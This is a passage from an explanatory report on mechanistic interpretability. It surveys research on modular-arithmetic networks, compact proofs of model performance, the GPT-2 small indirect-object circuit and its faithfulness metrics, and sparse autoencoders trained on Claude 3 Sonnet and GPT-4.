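The second factor is the clock's score. The first factor shrinks to zero as $a$ and $b$ approach opposite sides of the circle, so the network should be less confident on such pairs. Zhong and colleagues confirmed this. When they kept only one circle, a pizza network answered 32.8% of inputs correctly and failed completely at certain distances between $a$ and $b$. With three circles, its accuracy reached 91.4%, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

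On one isolated circle of this network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits. The clock formula, which is wrong for this network, still explained about 75%. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports a similar overlap in artificial data, where the building blocks of each method accounted for 81% of the variance produced by the other. Explaining 95% of the variance, for example, therefore can't by itself establish that a network uses a particular algorithm. Tests for which the candidate algorithms predict different results are much better evidence, and one such test uses the distance between $a$ and $b$.

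As Zhong and colleagues moved gradually from fixed to ordinary attention, the method the networks learned switched fairly sharply from the pizza to the clock, and the switch came later in wider networks. Many networks used neither method in a recognisable form, though all of them answered the test questions perfectly. Only 34% of the one-layer networks had embeddings that formed circles, and for networks with two to four layers the figure was between 6% and 12%. The cutoff for a circle was strict, so some of the others may have come close. But the rest also included lines and three-dimensional curves, which the researchers left for later study, so even the best-explained task in the field had solutions that nobody had yet explained.

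### Two explanations of one network

Researchers also disagreed about networks with the same design and the same task, which was composing permutations of five objects. There are 120 permutations, or ways to rearrange the objects, and doing one after another always has the same effect as a single permutation. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) describes the task as completing a multiplication table in which the network sees some of the 14,400 cells and has to fill in the others.

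In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) argued that the networks turn each permutation into a matrix and multiply the matrices. Mathematicians call this mapping a representation. The clock is a special case in which the matrices are rotations of a circle.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same kind of network and argued for a different algorithm, based on sorting permutations into classes called cosets. For example, one coset contains all the permutations that move object 1 to place 5. If the first permutation moves object 1 to place 3, and the second moves whatever is in place 3 to place 5, the combined permutation belongs to this coset. Enough such facts determine the answer. Stander and colleagues claimed to have "completely" reverse engineered their networks, and presented the disagreement as a warning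 about interpretability research.

Both teams had looked for structure in the weights and found it. To decide between them, someone needed a way to score explanations.

### Scoring an explanation by the proof it permits

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to score how well someone understands a network. Anyone can prove how accurate a small network is by running it on every input, but someone who understands the network should be able to prove nearly as much with far less computation. The score has two parts, the length of the proof (roughly, the number of arithmetic operations) and the tightness of the bound (how close the guaranteed accuracy is to the true accuracy).

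This test is stricter than ordinary ablation because a proof has to assume that the unexplained parts take the values that do the most damage, even if those parts are actually harmless.

They tried the idea on 151 one-layer transformers without MLP blocks, which had to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The explanation is simple. The head gives about 3.4 times more attention to a number than to the next smaller one, and copies what it attends to. Gross and colleagues turned different amounts of this knowledge into 102 kinds of proof, of which these are three:

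| What the proof does | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs all 16.8 million inputs | 99.9% | 141 trillion | 1.1 billion |
| Checks only inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million | 16,384 |
| Also groups the smaller numbers together | 70.2% | 2 million | 8,192 |

The last column counts the quantities one would still have to measure to describe the network's behaviour, if the explanation is right. Using a little understanding of the network reduced the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about four million and lowered the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. Reducing the computation by another factor of 16 lowered the guarantee by 25 more points, and further simplifications brought it down to 28%. For proofs of a given length, the bounds were tighter for networks that the explanation fitted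 more closely.

The main obstacle was noise. One pattern, "attend to larger numbers", dominated the matrix that determines attention in these networks. It was about 620 times stronger than the next pattern, so little else remained. But that matrix is a product of several others, and the researchers also tried simplifying each of these separately. Each simplification introduced a small error, and for the proof they had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

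The real errors mostly don't build up like this, but nobody could explain why without multiplying out the matrices, which the proof was supposed to avoid. Gross and colleagues suspected that often no short explanation exists. This would be a serious problem for larger models, where errors can pass through dozens of layers. They suggested settling for arguments about typical errors, which would be easier but would no longer be proofs.

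A bound can be weak even when the explanation is good, because the bound depends partly on how skilfully someone writes the proof. Leaving out one trick for estimating sums lowered the guarantee from 70.2% to 34.9%, though the proof stayed about the same length.

### What the proofs settled

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied the method to the dispute about permutations and found structure that both teams had overlooked. The networks contain small sets of vectors, for example five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and the matrices of Chughtai and colleagues shuffle these vectors just as the permutations shuffle the five objects. A matrix therefore moves vector 1 to vector 5 exactly when the corresponding permutation belongs to a particular coset. The two teams had apparently each described part of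 the same mechanism.

For 45% of the networks, the combined explanation gave a guarantee of at least 95% accuracy, with a proof that ran three times faster than checking every input. The two earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee. This is good evidence for the new account, though more than half of the networks had no guarantee that strong. Stander and colleagues' claim to have completely explained a network with a single hidden layer had lasted less than a year.

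Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, took on the MLP block that earlier work on modular addition had left unexplained. Zhong and colleagues had found out what it does in pizza networks by running every input through it, which describes the block but doesn't explain it. Yip and colleagues noticed that each neuron responds most strongly at its own angle $\phi$, that these angles are spread fairly evenly around the circle, and that each neuron's effect on the answers is a wave shifted by almost exactly $2\phi$. Adding up the neurons therefore resembles adding up thin rectangles to estimate the area under a curve. The exact area is

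$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(w_k c+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

and this is the score that the network needs, apart from the factor that depends on $a-b$. With a few hundred neurons, the rectangles came within 3% to 5% of the exact area.

Their work also corrected the earlier account of the pizza algorithm. In a network built to use that algorithm, the clock formula fitted the logits better, explaining 98% of the variance against 86% for the pizza formula. It fitted better because of weaker waves at twice each main frequency, which boost the right answer when $a$ and $b$ are nearly opposite. Zhong and colleagues had seen these waves as extra circles and concluded that they hardly affected the final predictions.

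The measured error was 3% to 5%, but without running every input, Yip and colleagues could prove only an upper bound of 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. They attributed the gap to not completely understanding how the network places its rectangles. Of the 151 networks they trained, 100 matched the explanation's basic structure in every neuron.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) observed that networks without attention had used far more frequencies than transformers, and proposed one abstract algorithm to cover the different cases. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommended using compact proofs to grade the accuracy and simplicity of mechanistic explanations in general. However, the proofs by Gross, Wu and Yip and their colleagues were all for one-layer networks.

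### Why these networks were explainable

Researchers could run these networks on every input. But a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible two-token prompts and about 3 × 10²³ five-token prompts. Nobody can check an explanation on all of them, so a neuron like the third one in the earlier example, which activates only above 100, could go unnoticed.

The task also had a known right answer for every input, the sum modulo 113. This provided the formal definition of good performance that a compact proof needs, but no one has a comparable definition for answers to ordinary questions.

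Networks that multiply modulo 113 seemed to use a messier algorithm than those that add, with no small set of key frequencies. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), they looked messier because they had been analysed with tools made for addition. Multiplication turns into addition if each number is written as a power of the same base. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Once the numbers were arranged by their exponents, the circles reappeared. Researchers knew to try this arrangement because mathematicians had worked out the theory long before anyone trained these networks. There is no such theory for most of what a language model does, such as judging whether a sentence is rude.

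Weight decay had also simplified the network by removing memorised answers that the general method made unnecessary. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never grokked. A language model, by contrast, has to memorise a lot, because no general rule predicts that "Obama" follows "Barack". Even with all these advantages, the analysis took a great deal of manual work, according to Nanda and colleagues, who wrote that larger models would probably require automated methods.

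Some of the same structure also occurs in language models, which are not trained only on sums. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a finding by Feucht and colleagues that Llama-3.1-8B uses one addition mechanism for months, weekdays and times of day. The mechanism consists of circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 numbers. A circle that repeats every 10, for instance, can keep track of the last digit. But addition is a small part of what Llama does, and its mathematics is already known. Even for addition, the essay's case for trusting the model on new sums holds only as long as the model keeps using this mechanism to produce its answers.

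## One grammatical task in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small is the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and it learned from ordinary web text. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how it completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". John is the subject of the second clause and the next word should be its indirect object, "Mary", so the task is called indirect object identification. Nanda, in *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, described the result as "maybe the third example of a well understood circuit in a real model".

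The researchers generated their sentences from 15 templates and a list of 100 first names, with the two names in either order. They scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. The average across 100,000 sentences was 3.56, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". The correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences.

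### How 26 heads find the name

One simple way to solve the task is to list the names so far, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues argued that 26 of the model's 144 heads do this. They found these heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, a selective form of ablation. They ran the model on a normal sentence, but replaced what one head sends directly to one later component with what it would have sent if the sentence had contained three unrelated names. A fall in the logit difference showed that the connection mattered.

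The computation starts at the second "John". Three *duplicate token heads* attend from there to the first "John" and record its position. Two *previous token heads* and four *induction heads* get the same result in two steps. The previous token heads store at "went" that the word before it was "John", and the induction heads then attend from the second "John" to "went". In the "Aunt Sally" example, an induction head copied the word it attended to into the prediction. Here, the induction heads' output instead marks that "John" is a repeat and where it first appeared.

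Four *S-inhibition heads* (S for subject) carry this information to the last word, "to". They attend mostly to the second "John", and their output reduces the attention that later heads pay to the first one. The output contains two signals, one for the name itself and one for its position. Wang and colleagues separated them by inserting the output of these heads from altered sentences, in which one signal or both pointed to the wrong name. The resulting logit differences roughly followed the formula

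$$2.31\,S_{pos} + 0.99\,S_{tok}$$

where $S_{pos}$ is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it is inverted, and $S_{tok}$ is the same for the name, or 0 for an unrelated name. So position matters more than twice as much. Inverting the position signal alone was enough to make the model prefer "John", with a measured difference of −0.99.

Three *name mover heads* then produce the answer. At the word "to", they attend to the earlier names, mainly "Mary" because of the inhibition, and copy what they attend to. The researchers checked the copying separately by calculating what each head would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

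Two *negative name mover heads* instead lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculated that they make the model's predictions less confident, which would reduce its loss when it is wrong.

The researchers found the last class unexpectedly, when they knocked out all three name movers at once and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which had contributed little before, had taken over the copying. The researchers picked the eight with the largest effect and called them *backup name mover heads*. Only four of these behave much like ordinary name movers, and one normally favours the wrong name. The cause may be dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them, but Wang and colleagues did not test this.

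Backup heads are a problem for ablation in general. If removing a component changes nothing, the component may be irrelevant, or it may normally contribute to the task but have a backup that takes over when it is removed.

### Faithfulness, circuit completeness and minimality

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues knocked out every head outside it by replacing the head's activation with its average over sentences that contain three unrelated names. This removes information about which name occurs twice but keeps whatever is the same in every sentence of a template, such as that the next word should be a name. Below, $M$ is the whole model, $C$ is the circuit and $F$ is the average logit difference. For a set of heads $K$, $M \setminus K$ is the model with those heads knocked out, and $C \setminus K$ is the circuit without them.

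*Faithfulness* requires the circuit to perform about as well as the model, so this gap should be small:

$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

It was 0.46, which means that the circuit recovered 87% of the model's 3.56.

Faithfulness can't detect missing backups. Take a circuit that includes the name movers but none of the backup heads. It can score well, because the backups do little while the name movers are working. But if we knock out the name movers in both, the circuit has nothing left to copy the name with, while the model loses only 5%. *Circuit completeness* therefore requires the two to stay similar after any such removal. For every set of heads $K$ in the circuit,

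$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. With 26 heads there are about 67 million such sets, too many to test. The researchers tried random sets and then whole classes of heads, and the gaps were small. They also ran a search that added heads to $K$ one at a time to make the gap as large as possible, and there the circuit failed. The gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. (That this matches the faithfulness figure is a coincidence.) One of the sets that the search found contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head, and nobody could say what such a mixture had in common. The circuit was therefore missing something important, but the test gave little indication of what.

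*Minimality* requires every component to matter. For each head $v$ in the circuit, there should be some set $K$ for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. For example, with all four S-inhibition heads removed, the circuit's logit difference was 0.24, and restoring one of them raised it to 0.92. That head therefore scores 0.68, or 19% of the full effect. Every head reached at least 1%, though two of the backup heads barely did.

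Wang and colleagues also tested a cruder circuit with half as many heads and no backup or negative heads. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, so it was more faithful than the full circuit. Knocking out random sets or whole classes of heads showed that it was incomplete, but both circuits did about equally badly in the search for the worst case.

### One contrast on one kind of sentence

Even a circuit that met all three criteria would explain only why the model ranks "Mary" above "John". GPT-2 small gave the correct name an average probability of 49%, so about half of the probability went to other tokens, which the logit difference mostly doesn't measure. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on the same task, probably so far below 99.3% because the correct name had to be more likely than every other token, not just one other name.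 A circuit found by comparing two names may not explain why the model fails that test on a fifth of the sentences.

The researchers also left the MLP blocks running and didn't explain them. Knocking out any one block after the first did little harm, but knocking out all the later blocks together lowered the logit difference to −1.1, so the model preferred the wrong name. Wang and colleagues also didn't work out why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do. Judged by the five questions at the start of this report, this explanation covers part of one small model on 15 templates, and it took extensive manual work.

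### How the score depends on the test

The 87% figure also depends on the ablation method. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They then retested the indirect object circuit, varying one choice at a time.

One choice is whether to replace heads or connections. Replacing a head's output changes what every later component receives, while replacing a connection changes what only one of them receives. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by replacing heads. When Miller and colleagues instead replaced connections at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit's output favored the correct name more strongly than the full model's did. This worried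 them because this test best matches the original hypothesis.

Using activations from a single altered sentence instead of an average lowered the score, as did ablating at every token position. The score also depended on the order of the two names and on how many sentences were averaged.

Even the order of the arithmetic affects the score. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Averaging first gives 1.75 out of 2.05, or 85%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 500%, which average 288%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores on the real data when they calculated the percentages first.

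The scores on individual sentences are the more serious problem. Miller and colleagues found that the middle half of the scores could span as much as 50 percentage points, and that a few scores ran to tens of thousands of percent. The most extreme values presumably come from sentences on which the model hardly prefers either name, since the score then divides by a number close to zero, but that can't explain away the wide spread in the middle half. On many sentences the circuit is much too weak or much too strong, and these errors partly cancel in the average. The 87% figure is therefore little help in judging whether the explanation holds for a particular sentence.

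Settling on one correct method is difficult, as Miller and colleagues showed using a tiny transformer that other researchers had built by hand, so that its algorithm was known. The transformer computes what share of the characters so far are the letter x, which requires each token's position. One connection carries only this position information, which is the same for every input. Replacing the connection's value with zero breaks the network, which implies that the connection belongs to the circuit. Replacing it with the value from another input changes nothing, which implies that it doesn't. Both conclusions are right because the two methods test different things. In GPT-2 small, replacing values with zeros would test a circuit that includes the step of determining that a name should come next, while replacing them with averages treats that step as given.

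So a circuit is correct only relative to a choice of ablation, and a percentage means little unless that choice is stated. This matters even more for programs that search for circuits automatically, because they optimise such scores. Three of these programs had seemed to make mistakes on the hand-built networks, but all three found exactly the right circuit once Miller and colleagues judged them by the type of ablation the programs used. Researchers have also proved that several different circuits can fit the same behaviour.

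### Comparing the circuit with random ones

A score of 87% would be unimpressive if most large pieces of the model scored about as well. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) checked this for six published circuits. Two came from hand-built networks and were used to validate the tests. The other four came from trained models, two from GPT-2 small and two from toy transformers.

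Three of their tests were very strict:

- *Equivalence:* the circuit and the model should each do better on about half of the inputs. The indirect object circuit did better on 24%, when the test allowed anything from 40% to 60%.
- *Independence:* if the circuit does all the work, then the performance of what remains without it should be unrelated to the model's performance. The two were related (p = 0.01).
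- *Minimality:* every connection should matter more than connections that the researchers added at random. Some did not, and removing about 20% of the circuit's connections made little difference.

The indirect object circuit failed all three tests, as did the other circuit from GPT-2 small, which completes phrases like "the war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. The hand-built circuits passed all three. Among the circuits from trained models, an induction circuit in a two-layer transformer without MLP blocks did best, passing two.

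The indirect object circuit failed the equivalence test, which is unsurprising because its average is 13% below the model's. Comparisons with random circuits are more informative, and they show that the circuit, despite its gaps, is far from an arbitrary selection of heads. It was significantly more faithful than random circuits that contained 90% of the model, and removing it did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size.

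When Shi and colleagues replaced activations with those from sentences with other names, knocking out the circuit oddly did more damage than knocking out the entire model. They concluded that the damage from removing a circuit can't by itself measure the circuit's quality.

### Looking for the same variables with sparse autoencoders

Researchers can also use this circuit to test SAEs, because they know roughly which information it uses. Normally nobody knows which features an SAE should find, but for this circuit, features for three variables should be enough: the indirect object's name, the subject's name, and which of the two comes first.

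In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) first built a dictionary of directions by hand. To get the direction for "Mary as indirect object", they averaged a head's activations over all sentences with that property and subtracted the overall average. They could approximate any activation in the circuit by adding three such directions to the overall average. To change Mary to Anna inside the model, they subtracted Mary's direction and added Anna's. In at least 80% of cases, the model made the same prediction as when they inserted the activation from a sentence that contained the new name.

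They then trained SAEs, which had to find features without being told the variables. SAEs trained only on sentences from this task did moderately well. By changing up to six entries, the researchers could switch the order of the names, but they could change the indirect object only to a small extent. SAEs trained on general web text, which is how researchers normally use them, did worse. Edits often required changing 32 or more entries, which replaced almost the whole reconstruction. These SAEs did about as well as SAEs trained on the task but forced to use random directions.

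The same web-text SAEs did well when the researchers judged them only by interpreting their features. Many features were active on recognisable things, such as one name in one position, and these matched the known roles of the attention heads. An SAE can therefore have interpretable features and still work poorly for changing what the model does.

The SAEs missed some variables almost entirely. One name mover head uses both names to determine where it attends, but the SAEs found features for the indirect object's name and hardly any for the subject's. The subject's directions were slightly shorter than the indirect object's, and when Makelov and colleagues shrank the latter, features for the subject began to appear. An SAE can therefore miss a variable that the model uses because another variable in the same place is a little stronger. The researchers hadn't tuned their SAEs thoroughly, and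 better training might improve these results.

### Predictions from a partial circuit

Even if the circuit is an incomplete explanation, it can still be right about something. According to Wang and colleagues, the model finds the answer by detecting which name occurs twice. It should therefore struggle when both names do, for example when the sentence "Mary had a good day" stands between the two clauses. In their tests of such sentences, the share on which the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the added sentence repeated John's name instead of Mary's, the share was 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the increase.

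This is a real success because the prediction concerned a kind of sentence the researchers had not used to find the circuit. Makelov and colleagues found further support for the account when they edited three variables taken from it and saw the expected effect.

However, the prediction was only about the direction of the change. A model that simply discarded every repeated name would have no name left in these sentences, but GPT-2 small still ranked the right one higher 77% of the time. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", a behavior the original analysis did not cover. Wang and colleagues conceded that someone could have thought of such sentences without knowing the circuit.

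We can thus use a partial circuit to decide where to look for errors and to predict which way an intervention will push the answer, which is enough for many practical purposes. But we can't use it to predict the size of the effect on a particular sentence, or to rule out that another mechanism takes over on untested sentences.

### Circuits in larger models

Wang and colleagues briefly examined GPT-2 medium, which is about three times as large. Again, only a few heads directly affected the answer, but some of them attended to neither name, so the explanation for the small model did not apply unchanged.

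Manual work of this kind is too slow for models with billions of weights, so later researchers have tried to automate it. Others train models with mostly zero weights so that the circuits are smaller. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (Uddin, Alam and Pasha, 2026) makes the most ambitious claim, that its method finds circuits in models of up to 70 billion parameters. The method learns a dictionary of features for each layer, estimates how strongly each feature affects later ones, and groups related features. A second neural network then selects the groups that probably belong to the circuit, and the researchers check the result by ablation. For modular addition, they report circuits of 49 to 347 features that preserve 91% of the model's performance.

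These figures are much weaker evidence than they seem. Uddin and colleagues measure preservation by dividing the circuit's accuracy by the model's. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and its circuit answers a different 80 correctly, the score is 100%, even though the two could agree on only 60 questions. This is a worse version of the earlier problem with averages. Uddin and colleagues also acknowledge that 15–20% of the variance in the activations remains unexplained, that finding and validating circuits with the same kind of ablation is circular, and that people may not be able to understand a circuit with several hundred features. Their method also leaves out circuits made of attention heads, such as the one in GPT-2 small, whose 26 components are all attention heads.

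## Sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

Searching for circuits by hand is slow, but training an SAE once yields a dictionary of candidate features. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues had trained SAEs only on the activations of a one-layer model.

Two studies extended the method to commercial models in the spring of 2024, about two weeks apart. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) trained one on OpenAI's GPT-4.

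### 34 million entries for one layer of Claude

Anthropic's researchers recorded the residual stream at one point, halfway through the model. They chose the middle because they expected to find abstract features there, and the residual stream because it is narrower than an MLP layer, so the SAE needs less compute. They trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million dictionary entries. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

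Many entries were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. In the largest dictionary, 65% were dead, which leaves about 12 million working entries. Amodei's figure of over 30 million features apparently includes the dead ones. Without them, the features found fall from about 3% to about 1% of his guess of a billion concepts.

The best-known entry is active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. It responds to the bridge in Chinese, Russian and Greek, and in pictures, although the SAE's training data contained only text. When the researchers held the entry's strength at ten times its highest observed value, Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

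This is good evidence that the direction is related to the bridge, because the researchers named the entry from texts where it was active and then tested it on a prompt where it was inactive. But ten times the maximum is far outside the normal range, so the experiment shows little about how Claude uses this direction in ordinary text.

An entry for errors in code was active on a division by zero and on a misspelled variable name in three programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. When the researchers held the entry at three times its maximum, Claude printed an error message for a correct program. When they held it at a large negative value, Claude printed the result a faulty program would have given without the fault. The researchers suspected that many other entries also represent coding errors, so watching this one would not reveal every error Claude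 detects.

The researchers picked these entries because they were easy to interpret. For a fairer comparison, they took 100 entries and 100 neurons at random, had another Claude model describe each one, and tested how well the descriptions predicted activations on new text. The descriptions of entries were significantly more accurate on average. Most entries also did not simply duplicate individual neurons, since for 82% of a random sample, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation with the entry above 0.3.

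Templeton and colleagues found that when any of the four entries they studied most closely was strongly active, its concept was nearly always present. They had more trouble checking whether an entry is reliably active when its concept is present. Anyone using an entry for deception as an alarm needs to know this, because an inactive entry is reassuring only if it rarely misses deception.

### Concepts without an entry

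Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough when asked, and dozens of streets in many of them, but the largest sparse autoencoder trained on the model had features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

Whether a concept had an entry depended mostly on how often it occurs in text. The researchers counted mentions of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods in data similar to the SAEs' training data. They found that a concept had a 50% chance of having its own entry when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working entries. For the largest dictionary, that is a little less than one mention in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working entries.

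The information may still be in the reconstruction. Entries for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. But someone who searched the dictionary for New York City would find no single entry and would have to guess the combination.

Larger dictionaries also split concepts that smaller ones already have. The smallest dictionary had one entry for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven. It is unclear where this splitting should stop, and therefore what a complete dictionary would contain. Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of how many features Claude has, and doubted that "all the features" was the right way to frame the question.

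### 16 million entries for one layer of GPT-4

OpenAI's SAE rebuilt the residual stream five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, and it learned from 40 billion tokens of text. It used the design that keeps only the $K$ largest strengths, which avoids shrinkage. To keep entries alive, Gao and colleagues started the encoder and decoder with the same directions and trained dead entries to rebuild whatever the others had missed. Only 7% of the entries ended up dead, so this dictionary had more working entries than Anthropic's largest one:

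| Dictionary | Entries | Dead | Working entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, small | 1 million | 2% | 1 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, medium | 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, large | 34 million | 65% | 12 million |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | 15 million |

Even a working entry may not be understood. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), which announced the study, reports that many entries were active with no clear pattern and that the researchers had no good way to check their interpretations. Gao and colleagues also used pieces of text only 64 tokens long, which they thought might be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

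A description of a feature can seem more accurate than it is. The researchers give the example of a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "active on the word stop" scores well on a test OpenAI used in 2023 because it covers every case where the feature is active, but it also covers many where the feature is inactive.

Gao and colleagues tested explanations and reconstruction together on GPT-2 small. A program explained each entry with short token patterns, some with gaps that any token could fill. The researchers then calculated the entries' strengths from these explanations instead of taking them from the SAE, rebuilt the activations, and ran the rest of GPT-2 on them. The resulting predictions were better than those of a weak baseline, a table of which token tends to follow which. The patterns were very simple, so richer explanations would probably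 do better.

### Two measures of what is lost

Researchers measure the quality of a reconstruction in two ways. The first is the share of variance explained. With $\bar z$ for the average activation, it is

$$1 - \frac{\sum \lVert z - \hat z \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert z - \bar z \rVert^2}$$

The second is the effect on the model's predictions. The researcher replaces the real activation $z$ with the reconstruction $\hat z$, runs the later layers as usual, and records how much the loss rises.

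Explained variance and the increase in the model's loss can give very different results, because a direction with a lot of variance may matter little to the later layers. Suppose an activation has two coordinates that vary independently. The first is either 10 or −10, and the second is either 1 or −1. The later layers use only the second, which determines whether the next word is "yes" or "no". An SAE that rebuilds the first coordinate and sets the second to zero explains 100/101 of the variance, or about 99%. But the model then gives "yes" and "no" equal probability, so its loss rises from 0 to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. An SAE that rebuilds only the second coordinate explains about 1% of the variance but leaves the predictions unchanged.

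Real SAEs are less extreme. Gao and colleagues found that when they varied only the dictionary size, the rise in loss shrank very regularly as reconstruction error fell. But training rewards an SAE for reconstructing large directions whether or not the later layers use them.

Researchers often judge a rise in loss by comparing it with the rise caused by replacing the activation with zeros. On this scale, OpenAI's SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss. Gao and colleagues considered such figures uninformative, because zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much that even a very poor reconstruction scores well. They preferred to measure how much compute it would take to train a model with the same loss. With the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute.

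Both figures describe the same SAE, and an example with invented numbers shows how both can be true. Suppose that GPT-4's loss is 2.00 and that replacing the activation with zeros raises it to 12.00. Recovering 98.2% of this gap leaves a loss of 2.18. A language model's loss falls slowly as training compute grows, so even this small increase of 0.18 can match the effect of a large cut in compute. If the last tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.18, a model trained with a tenth of the compute would also have a loss of 2.18.

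The 10% figure means that losing what the SAE missed at this one layer hurt GPT-4's predictions about as much as removing the last 90% of its training compute. It is not a share of GPT-4's knowledge or features. The average also doesn't show which predictions got worse. A rise of 0.18 in loss could come from slightly worse predictions everywhere, or from a rise of 9 on one token in fifty and no change on the rest. The second case would be much more worrying to someone who wants to predict behaviour on rare inputs.

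### The error that larger dictionaries leave

One might hope that a big enough dictionary would remove the error. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to their SAEs for GPT-4, which gives the unexplained share of the variance for a dictionary with $n$ entries, of which $K$ are active:

$$L(n,K) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln K - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln K \ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln K}$$

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, but the second does not depend on $n$ at all. With 128 active entries, the formula gives these values:

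| Entries | First term | Second term | Total unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 5% | 18% | 23% |
| 1 billion | 2% | 18% | 20% |
| 1 trillion | 0.5% | 18% | 18% |

The last two rows extrapolate far beyond any dictionary OpenAI trained, so they should not be taken as forecasts. Allowing more active entries lowers the second term, but only slowly. A dictionary with nearly as many active entries as the stream has dimensions can also reconstruct any activation without finding any structure. Gao and colleagues suggested that activations may contain something other than sparse features, which in the extreme case would be unstructured noise.

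Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied this leftover in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They used public SAEs for two of Google's Gemma 2 models and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, all open-weight models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. For about 247,000 activations, they tried to predict the SAE's error from the original activation with a linear formula.

Such a formula should work well if the dictionary lacks some features. Suppose that activations have two coordinates and that the dictionary's only entry is the direction (1, 0). The error for an activation $(x, y)$ is then $(0, y)$, which is a linear function of the activation. If the error instead depended on the product $xy$, no linear formula would capture it completely.

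About half of the error was linearly predictable, though the share ranged from 15% to 72% across SAEs. The size of the error was easier to predict than its direction. Larger SAEs did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones, so a small SAE's failures are a good predictor of a larger one's.

The other part, which Engels and colleagues called nonlinear error, stayed about the same in the middle layers of both Gemma models across dictionaries whose sizes differed by orders of magnitude, as long as the number of active entries was fixed. In other layers it seemed to shrink somewhat. A better way of choosing the active entries reduced the total error by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged, so a poor encoder was not its main cause.

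The nonlinear part also affects the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added either part back to the reconstruction, the predictions improved roughly in proportion to that part's size. They also trained new SAEs on the two parts separately. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the other, and its entries were slightly harder to interpret. These differences fit the view that the nonlinear part contains fewer undiscovered features, but they are too small to establish what it contains.

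### The price of a full dictionary

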